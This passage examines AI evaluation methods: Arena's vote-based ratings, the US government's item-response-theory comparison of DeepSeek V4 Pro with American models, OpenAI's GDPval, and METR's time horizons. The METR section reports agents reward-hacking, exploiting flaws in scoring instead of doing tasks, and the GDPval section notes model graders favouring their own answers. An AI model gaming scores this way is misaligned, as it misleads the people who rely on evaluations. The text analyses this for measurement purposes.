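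Arena's remedy for luck in private tests is weaker. Since September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has tagged any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes. Arena had planned to use such a label only for companies that tested more than ten variants at once, and to require 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers every anonymously tested model but sets no minimum number of votes. It also doesn't require Arena to discard the earlier votes, so some of the selection effect may remain for a while.

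Companies can still test several variants in private. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no limit on the number beyond what Arena's systems can handle. Arena sends the results to the company privately, along with conversation data to help improve the models, and the company can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the company can't stop the test or suppress the score.

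Cohere had asked for five changes. Arena has adopted one, a public list of retired models, and partly addressed another. It now typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with some exceptions, and gives frequent match-ups less weight when calculating ratings. But it hasn't adopted the two changes aimed most directly at selective disclosure: publishing every private score and limiting each company to about three variants at a time.

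### What the votes measure

A vote records which answer a user liked better. This is often the more accurate or useful one, but people tend to ask about things they don't know, so they may not notice a mistake stated confidently. They can also prefer an answer for its length, layout or tone.

Arena's correction for this is called *style control*. It adds measurable features of the answers, such as length and formatting, to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

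log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + β × (difference in style)

Here the strengths are on a logarithmic scale, and the software estimates β, the effect of style, from all the votes. Suppose Alder beats Birch in 60% of votes but writes longer answers, and the longer answer wins 57% of the time when two models are equally strong. Removing the effect of length lowers Alder's share of the votes to about 53%.

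Style control can only adjust for features that somebody has measured. It also can't easily separate padding from extra length that makes an answer better by covering more. In August 2025, Arena made ratings without style control the default for its search leaderboard, after finding that style had different effects there.

Arena also corrects for biases in the voting itself. In 2025, it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, and it strengthened its existing filter for heavily repeated questions. It also discards votes from conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, which are less than 4% of the total. In 2026, it started turning some one-model chats into comparisons between two models partway through. In these comparisons, users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the earlier replies came from a model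 by the same developer. Arena now adjusts for both effects.

The questions depend on who visits the site. Singh and colleagues say its users lean towards software developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that is good at Russian could have risen in the ranking without improving. Questions also repeat from month to month, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

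Since November 2025, Arena has published separate rankings for eight occupational fields and for "expert" questions, the hardest 5.5%. A hospital or law firm will probably learn more from the ranking for its own field than from the general one.

Rankings for different kinds of work can differ sharply. On the general text list in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was only level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that had been on the leaderboard since February, and no OpenAI model made the top ten. In the same week, IT之家 listed Fable 5.2 first for building web pages, where GPT-6.2 Astra was fifth. Fable 5.2 also led Arena's ranking of agents by a wide margin. That ranking uses signs of success in longer tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. Everyday chat may be too easy to reveal much difference between the leading models.

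## A government measures a foreign rival: the US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

Arena turns users' votes into a rating for each model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, applies similar mathematics to right and wrong answers to estimate how far Chinese models trail American ones. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 Biden administration executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it.

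On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but put it about eight months behind the US frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a lag of about two months, since they showed V4 Pro matching Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

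### How right answers become a rating

CAISI uses a version of *item response theory*, a method from human testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is. Here the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

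A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. Arena's formula has the same form, with a second model in place of the task. Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, which here came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Because the method also estimates difficulty, it can compare models that took partly different tests.

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap between their abilities. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds:

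| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds of solving a given task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5 times as high. (The "triple" is rounded. CAISI's later reports say that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which would make the ratio about 14.)

The factor of 12.5 applies to the odds of solving a task, not to the number of tasks solved. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance. If DeepSeek's chance is 10%, GPT-5.5's is 58%, and if DeepSeek's is 90%, GPT-5.5's is 99%. On a test split evenly between the 10% tasks and the 90% tasks, DeepSeek would average 50% and GPT-5.5 about 79%.

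The formula gives GPT-5.5 the same advantage on every kind of task, but the two models score almost the same in mathematics and very differently in cybersecurity. DeepSeek's 800 is therefore a compromise between domains, and it depends on how much weight each one gets. CAISI weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and within each domain it weighted the benchmarks equally.

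DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 14 points on average if each of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's results table counts equally, but by 20 points if each domain does. Counting domains equally gives less weight to the three mathematics tests, on which all the models do well, and more to the one cyber test and the one abstract reasoning test.

### From a rating to a lag in months

To express a rating as a lag, a tester looks for the date when the leading country's models reached the same level. CAISI also fits a straight trend line to the frontier models of each country. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a report from July, explains that a model counts as frontier if it beats every earlier model from its country, and that the lines start with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support reasoning. With a straight line,

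lag in months = gap in points / points gained per month

If GPT-5 had a rating near 800, the US frontier gained about 460 points in roughly eight months, or nearly 60 a month. At that rate, the margin of ±28 points on DeepSeek's rating equals only about half a month of progress, so random error can't explain the difference between a two-month lag and an eight-month lag.

Under the same formula, the lag in months can change even if the gap in points stays the same. If US progress doubled to about 115 points a month, a model 460 points behind would be four months behind instead of eight. The lag also doesn't predict when a rival will catch up, since the leader keeps improving.

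### Where DeepSeek fell behind

DeepSeek's results varied greatly between tests:

| Test | Available to the public | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |
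| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (visual puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

On GPQA-Diamond, the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 is about 5 points before rounding, roughly equal to its 95% margin of error. On PortBench, the gap is 34 points, with a margin of about 12.

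In the US evaluation, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four of the six public tests of science, software and mathematics, and is within a point of it on a fifth. But it trails Opus by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek's figures had suggested that V4 Pro matched Opus.

### Tuned to public tests, or tested on American terms?

ollin, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, offered two explanations. DeepSeek may have tuned its model to public benchmarks, so that it does worse on tasks it hasn't prepared for. Or, less charitably, US models may do best on tests that only the US government can run. The commenter added that an evaluator who overlooks bugs affecting only certain models can tilt the result, and wouldn't have been surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation had reached the opposite conclusion.

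Tuning models to benchmarks is common. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter article about a later Chinese model, calls it standard practice at a remarkable number of AI companies, many of which buy training data for benchmarks on which they trail. Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests and that governments therefore need their own. But American developers tune their models too, so tuning explains DeepSeek's results only if DeepSeek did more of it or if DeepSeek's gains carried over less to new tasks.

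Developers can also choose which tests to report. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, counts the results that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published for its Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but it ranked behind Sol on Artificial Analysis's index. CAISI found the largest gaps for DeepSeek on tests that the company's report had left out.

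The grounds for suspecting the American tests are weaker than they look. The comment describes both PortBench and CTF-Archive as private, but CAISI lists CTF-Archive as public. ARC-AGI-2 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which is American but not part of the government. PortBench is therefore the only test in the table that the government both wrote and keeps private. Even without PortBench, DeepSeek trailed badly on two other tests.

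GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's cheaper model, showed almost the same pattern of scores as DeepSeek, which is also evidence against a general bias towards US models. It scored 32% on CTF-Archive and 41% on PortBench, slightly below DeepSeek's 44%, but 87% on GPQA-Diamond and at least 90% on all three mathematics tests.

It also suggests a third explanation, that the public tests have become too easy to separate a good model from an excellent one. Faulty tasks, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, can narrow the gaps between scores further. DeepSeek's model could then appear to match frontier models even if DeepSeek had not tuned it to the tests.

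The type of task may also matter. CTF-Archive and PortBench require a model to act over many steps, while the science and mathematics tests require only a single answer. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it scored 89.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, close to GPT-5's 89.8%, but only 40.0% on the hacking test Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

These explanations are compatible, and the published scores can't distinguish between them because the public and non-public tests also differ in type and difficulty. A tester could write new questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in GPQA-Diamond. If DeepSeek's score dropped on these and GPT-5.5's didn't, tuning or contamination would be the likely cause.

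### How fair the test was

CAISI took several steps to treat DeepSeek fairly. It says it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It ran V4 Pro on servers it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommends, which include maximum thinking and keeping the model's internal reasoning. ARC Prize's Standard harness had discarded that reasoning for GPT-6 Astra. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out errors in how it had set up the model.

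Outsiders can confirm only part of the advance commitment. Four of the nine tests had appeared in the December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, so CAISI can't have picked those to suit the V4 Pro result, but the three on which DeepSeek did worst were not among them. The reproduced GPQA-Diamond score shows that the model was working properly, but because the test is multiple-choice, the score doesn't show that the software for longer tasks suited the model.

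For those tasks, every model ran in the same simple agent harness, part of an open-source testing package called Inspect. Each also had the same budget in *weighted tokens*, a measure that counts text the model writes in full and text it reads at a discount:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

For example, an agent might write 100,000 tokens and read 200,000 different ones. Because the harness resends the conversation at every step, the agent's total input might reach 5 million tokens. It would have used 100,000 + 46,000 + 100,000 = 246,000 weighted tokens, about a quarter of the million that CAISI allowed per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive.

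CAISI tested the models in a common harness rather than giving each its strongest setup. It notes that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. It is unknown whether the common harness lowered DeepSeek's scores more than its rivals'.

DeepSeek's cyber score of 32% is also partly a prediction, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used the fitted formula to estimate the overall score. This is a legitimate use of item response theory, but it assumes that tasks that are hard for other models are also hard for V4 Pro. CAISI gives no margin of error for the estimate, which is the only cyber score in the table, and cyber makes up a fifth of the rating.

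Another inequality comes from how testers access closed models. In its July tests, CAISI ran Chinese models on its own servers but queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services. If it did the same in the spring, it sent its unpublished questions outside its own servers only when it tested American models. There is no evidence that anyone trained on them, but repeated testing would make them harder to keep secret.

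### The cost comparison

CAISI also compared DeepSeek's cost with that of one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, the only one left after it excluded models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. For tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

GPT-5.4 mini is a sensible match because its rating is close to DeepSeek's. But the comparison doesn't show how much money a company would save by switching from GPT-5.5, or how many more tasks would fail. CAISI also left out two of the three tests on which DeepSeek trailed the leading models most. It excluded PortBench because its cost method couldn't handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

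### Political pressure on the evaluator

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, has promoted these results as evidence of American success. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". In June 2026, Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones and for its partnerships with leading AI companies.

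The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It described CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, whereas Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant one. In its text, CAISI claims only that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months. CAISI doesn't appear to have replied publicly to this criticism or to the suspicion about its tests.

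There is more evidence of political control over what CAISI publishes than of distorted scores. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. CAISI still published two reports on Chinese models in July.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Khanna (2026) also pointed out that one head of CAISI had lost the job after four days and the next resigned after three months. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop.

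### The next two Chinese models

The July report covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. That implies a lag of about six months, compared with about eight for DeepSeek.

Part of this improvement may come from a change in the tests. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight tests given to both. On the eighth, CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it matched with V4 Pro. The July results table omits ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and adds ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working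 attacks.

GLM-5.2 may also have had an advantage in mathematics, because CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for those tests and says that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GPT-5.5's mathematics scores are the same as in May, before GLM-5.2 came out, so probably only GLM-5.2 received the prompt. But mathematics counts for only part of the rating, and GLM-5.2 was close to the maximum anyway.

CAISI then assessed Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result on the benchmark is gaining the ability to run one's own code on a target, which K3 did in none of the 41 tasks and the strongest models did in 20 on average.

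The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |

With only ten attempts each, the difference between 1 and 6 could be chance, but the average step and ExploitBench show a gap in the same direction. ExploitBench is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, so this gap doesn't depend on a secret government test. The two institutes turned off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the versions available to ordinary users would probably refuse more of these tasks.

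UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and its overall cyber rating is less certain than the other models' because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Regardless of K3's rank, its one complete attack shows that it can attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has initial access, at least when nobody is actively defending the network.

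### Why other measures give a different gap

The size of the gap has become an argument about regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the US lead limits how far American companies can slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Published estimates of the current lead vary widely:

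| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index | Chinese and US models | 2.7% |

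The two Epoch AI figures both come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but they measure different gaps. The seven months is the average gap between the countries over several years. That gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, so CAISI's eight is well within the range. The four months covers only 2026 and is the gap between models that people can download and models that they can't, regardless of country.

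Points on Epoch's index don't convert to months at a fixed rate either. Epoch AI says the four-month lag of open models amounts to 8 points on average, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out roughly eight months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so a new closed flagship can widen the gap by several points in a day. The lag grows by only one day in that time, because it is counted from when a closed model first reached the open model's level.

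The UK estimate comes from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, which reports that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. It names GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, the same models CAISI tested, so the choice of tests and American comparison models probably accounts for much of the difference. CAISI's own results also vary with these choices. It matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities with those of Opus 4.6, from February, which makes the lag in that field about four months instead of six.

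Stanford's 2.7% isn't comparable with any of these because it is a percentage difference between ratings based on users' votes. These ratings have no natural zero. A model 2.7% below a leader rated 1527 is 41 points behind and should win about 44% of votes against it. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at "around 3 percent", the lowest on record. Such a figure alone, though it sounds like near-equality, doesn't show how many more tasks the better model can do.

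The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that, after its release, Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, as American companies released new models. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on that index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of that 18-point gap is due to a new version of the index, which added tests that Chinese models do slightly less well on.

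## Human experts as the standard: GDPval and METR's time horizons

Two well-known measures use people, rather than other models, as the standard. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with that of someone in their own occupation. METR's *time horizon* uses the time a person needs for a task to measure its difficulty. By contrast, CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the US frontier by about eight months doesn't show whether either country's models can do a professional's work.

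### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and concierges, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. For each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, usually five. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by importance and frequency.

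The researchers then recruited people with at least four years' experience in these jobs (the average was 14) to write tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, called the *deliverable*. In one example, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to handling reservations. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and each task received an average of five human reviews. OpenAI published 220 of them, and the paper's scores come from these.

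Other professionals in the same occupation read the request and files, then ranked the unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The grading wasn't perfectly blind because the writing could reveal which model produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

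The graders often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined the agreement between two graders as

agreement = 1 − |g₁ − g₂|

Two graders agreed 71% of the time on average, compared with 50% if each had picked win or loss by coin toss. A single verdict is therefore fairly weak evidence, though averaging many of them helps.

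Claude Opus 4.1 came first in the paper, with 47.6% wins or ties, while GPT-5 scored about 39%. A competitor's win on OpenAI's own test is some evidence that OpenAI didn't design it to favor its models. However, the setups differed, because the researchers ran Claude through its own app, to include a new feature for creating files, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code.

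### What "beats or ties" counts

Counting ties as well as wins affects comparisons between models, as OpenAI's figures for two versions of GPT-5.2 show:

| Way of counting | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro | Pro's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 70.9% | 74.1% | 3.2 |
| Clear wins only | 49.8% | 60.0% | 10.2 |
| No ties | 61.0% | 67.6% | 6.6 |

Pro wins outright far more often, but Thinking gets more ties, so the headline score hides most of the difference.

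Counting ties also changes what score means equality with a professional. If a model is exactly as good as the professional, it should win as often as it loses. With a share T of ties, its score for wins or ties is then

(1 − T) / 2 + T = 50% + T / 2

GPT-5.2 Thinking tied in 21.1% of comparisons. Its score, which counts both wins and ties, was 70.9%, clearly above the roughly 61% at which wins would have equaled losses. A poster on *GDPval* at ICLR 2026 refers to a "50% parity line" but gives the top model's score as wins plus ties, so a model slightly above that line could still lose more often than it wins.

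### The latest scores, and who graded them

The most recent scores on the original GDPval are in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

These are OpenAI's own results. It had credited GPT-5.2's score to "expert human judges", but in April it didn't specify whether people or a model did the grading. This matters because OpenAI also has an automated grader, based on GPT-5, that agrees with human experts 66% of the time, and less often on the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues relate this lower agreement to evidence that models often favour their own answers.

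OpenAI also didn't report wins and ties separately. This hardly matters for GPT-5.5, which would have to tie in about 70% of comparisons to win only as often as it lost, and so be no better than the professionals. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figure is 35%, which is more plausible. GPT-5.5's lead over Claude is also uncertain. It is 4.6 points, and if OpenAI used the 220 public tasks, the margin of error on it could be as large as 7 points.

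TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) found it odd that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch of GPT-6 Astra, because the company defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work" and its president had just announced the AGI era. In November, OpenAI used GDPval again for GPT-6.2 Astra, but in an internal second version.

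Artificial Analysis runs an independent version, GDPval-AA, in which a judge model compares AI models' deliverables with each other to produce ratings like Arena's. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with a rating of 1890, ahead of GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis (2026) later ran Astra on GDPval tasks and reported that it needed 24 turns per task at maximum effort, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. GDPval-AA ratings compare models only with each other, so they can't confirm OpenAI's claim that its models have passed professionals.

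### What a GDPval score leaves out

A win rate counts all losses equally. When other experts reviewed the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23% of the ratings, the reviewers thought the model's work was better than the professional's.

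Someone also has to find the failures. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 produced its GDPval work at more than 11 times the speed of professionals, but this excludes checking. Patwardhan and colleagues give a formula for the time a professional needs when trying the model once and redoing the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's time, R the review time, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the professional needs alone. In the paper, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. At 11 times human speed, M is about 37 minutes. If every win or tie is good enough, GPT-5.2's expected time is 37 + 109 + 0.291 × 404, or about 264 minutes. That makes the professional about 1.5 times as fast as working alone, rather than 11 times. For GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the same formula gives a net loss of time.

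The tasks are also easier to start than most real work, because the request contains all the necessary context. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software or having a lot of unwritten knowledge.

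Some of the measured gap between GPT-5 and professionals also came from formatting faults that a longer prompt could fix. GPT-5 had left black squares in more than half of its PDF files. Adding instructions to check its layouts eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by 5 points.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced a measure that doesn't require anyone to compare a model's work with a person's. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps:

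1. METR hires professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the result is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

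The curve is logistic:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H / t)))

where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) points out that this is a form of item response theory, the method CAISI uses. The difference is that a task's difficulty comes from human time instead of from models' results.

Suppose an invented model, Alder, has a 50% horizon of four hours and a steepness of 0.6. One hour is four hours halved twice, so for a one-hour task log₂(4 / 1) = 2, and Alder's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77%. At the 80% point, b × log₂(H / t) must equal ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 halvings, and four hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. Alder's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

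The 50% figure is more stable because it depends less on the shape of the curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler curve, where an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task's human time. Alder's chance of success then halves with every additional four hours. On this curve, its 80% horizon is 77 minutes instead of 48, and its 99% horizon is 3.5 minutes instead of 1.2. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks and be sensitive to broken ones. If even 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%.

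Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unattended for two hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

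### How uncertain the horizons are

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 models again. Some horizons changed considerably:

| Model | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, new tasks | Confidence interval, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117 to 480 |
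| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170 to 729 |

GPT-5's horizon grew by 55% although the model hadn't changed. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, with a smaller effect from new testing software. The large overlap between the intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overstates the uncertainty about which is ahead, because METR tested both models on the same tasks.

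The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. In the old set, it had timed people on 6 of 14 such tasks. As models improved, the times used to distinguish the best ones therefore came to depend mostly on expert judgement. If the estimates for long tasks were all double the true times, the strongest models' horizons would be up to about double their correct values.

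According to METR, its results have also become more sensitive to its choices in analysing the data as models have solved more of the tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

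Cheating can have a much larger effect. METR's reviewers check for *reward hacks*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted these attempts. The lowest figure presumably treats them all as failures and the highest as successes. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than 4.5 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time METR measured for models since 2023. Two of the three figures are well above the 16-hour limit.

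METR doesn't appear to have released a newer set of tasks. Its tracker added no models between 8 May and mid-August, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, from October, still analyses the 228 tasks. That paper finds that how long a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes GPT-4's horizon of about 4 minutes.

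The limit also affects projections of the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) estimates when horizons will reach a working week (40 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours), and follows METR in leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours. This avoids unreliable data, but it also means that the projection to week-long tasks excludes the models closest to doing them.

### Which humans set the standard

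GDPval and METR compare models with quite different people:

| | GDPval | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | At least 4 years, average 14 | Average about 5 years |
| Field | 44 occupations | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity |
| Familiarity with the task | Based on their own work | New to the task |
| Tools | Those of their job | Generally the same as the AI agent's |
| Time | Reported by the experts, checked by reviewers | Measured for most tasks, estimated for most long ones |

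*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, asks testers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Testers should also give the human scores and report any differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

GDPval does well on the qualifications and recruitment of its professionals. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, after interviews, background checks and a quiz, and had at least five professionals per occupation. But each task has only one reference deliverable, so GDPval doesn't show how much professionals' work varies. A second professional who saw only the request might well lose to the first, who wrote it and knew exactly what it meant. A model that scores below parity with the first professional could therefore still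 match a typical member of the profession.

The reported times are also uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for the 220 public tasks in one place and 9.5 hours in another. The median is 5 hours, so a few very long tasks raise the average. An error in these times would affect any claim about speed or cost, but not the win rate.

The people METR timed knew nothing about the project before they started. METR compares them with new hires or freelancers and says their times are probably longer than an expert would need. If regular staff could do each task in a quarter of the time, a model with a two-hour horizon would have a 30-minute horizon by their standard. Using only successful attempts lowers the times for hard tasks, because those times then come from the more able people, as in ARC-AGI-3's human baseline.

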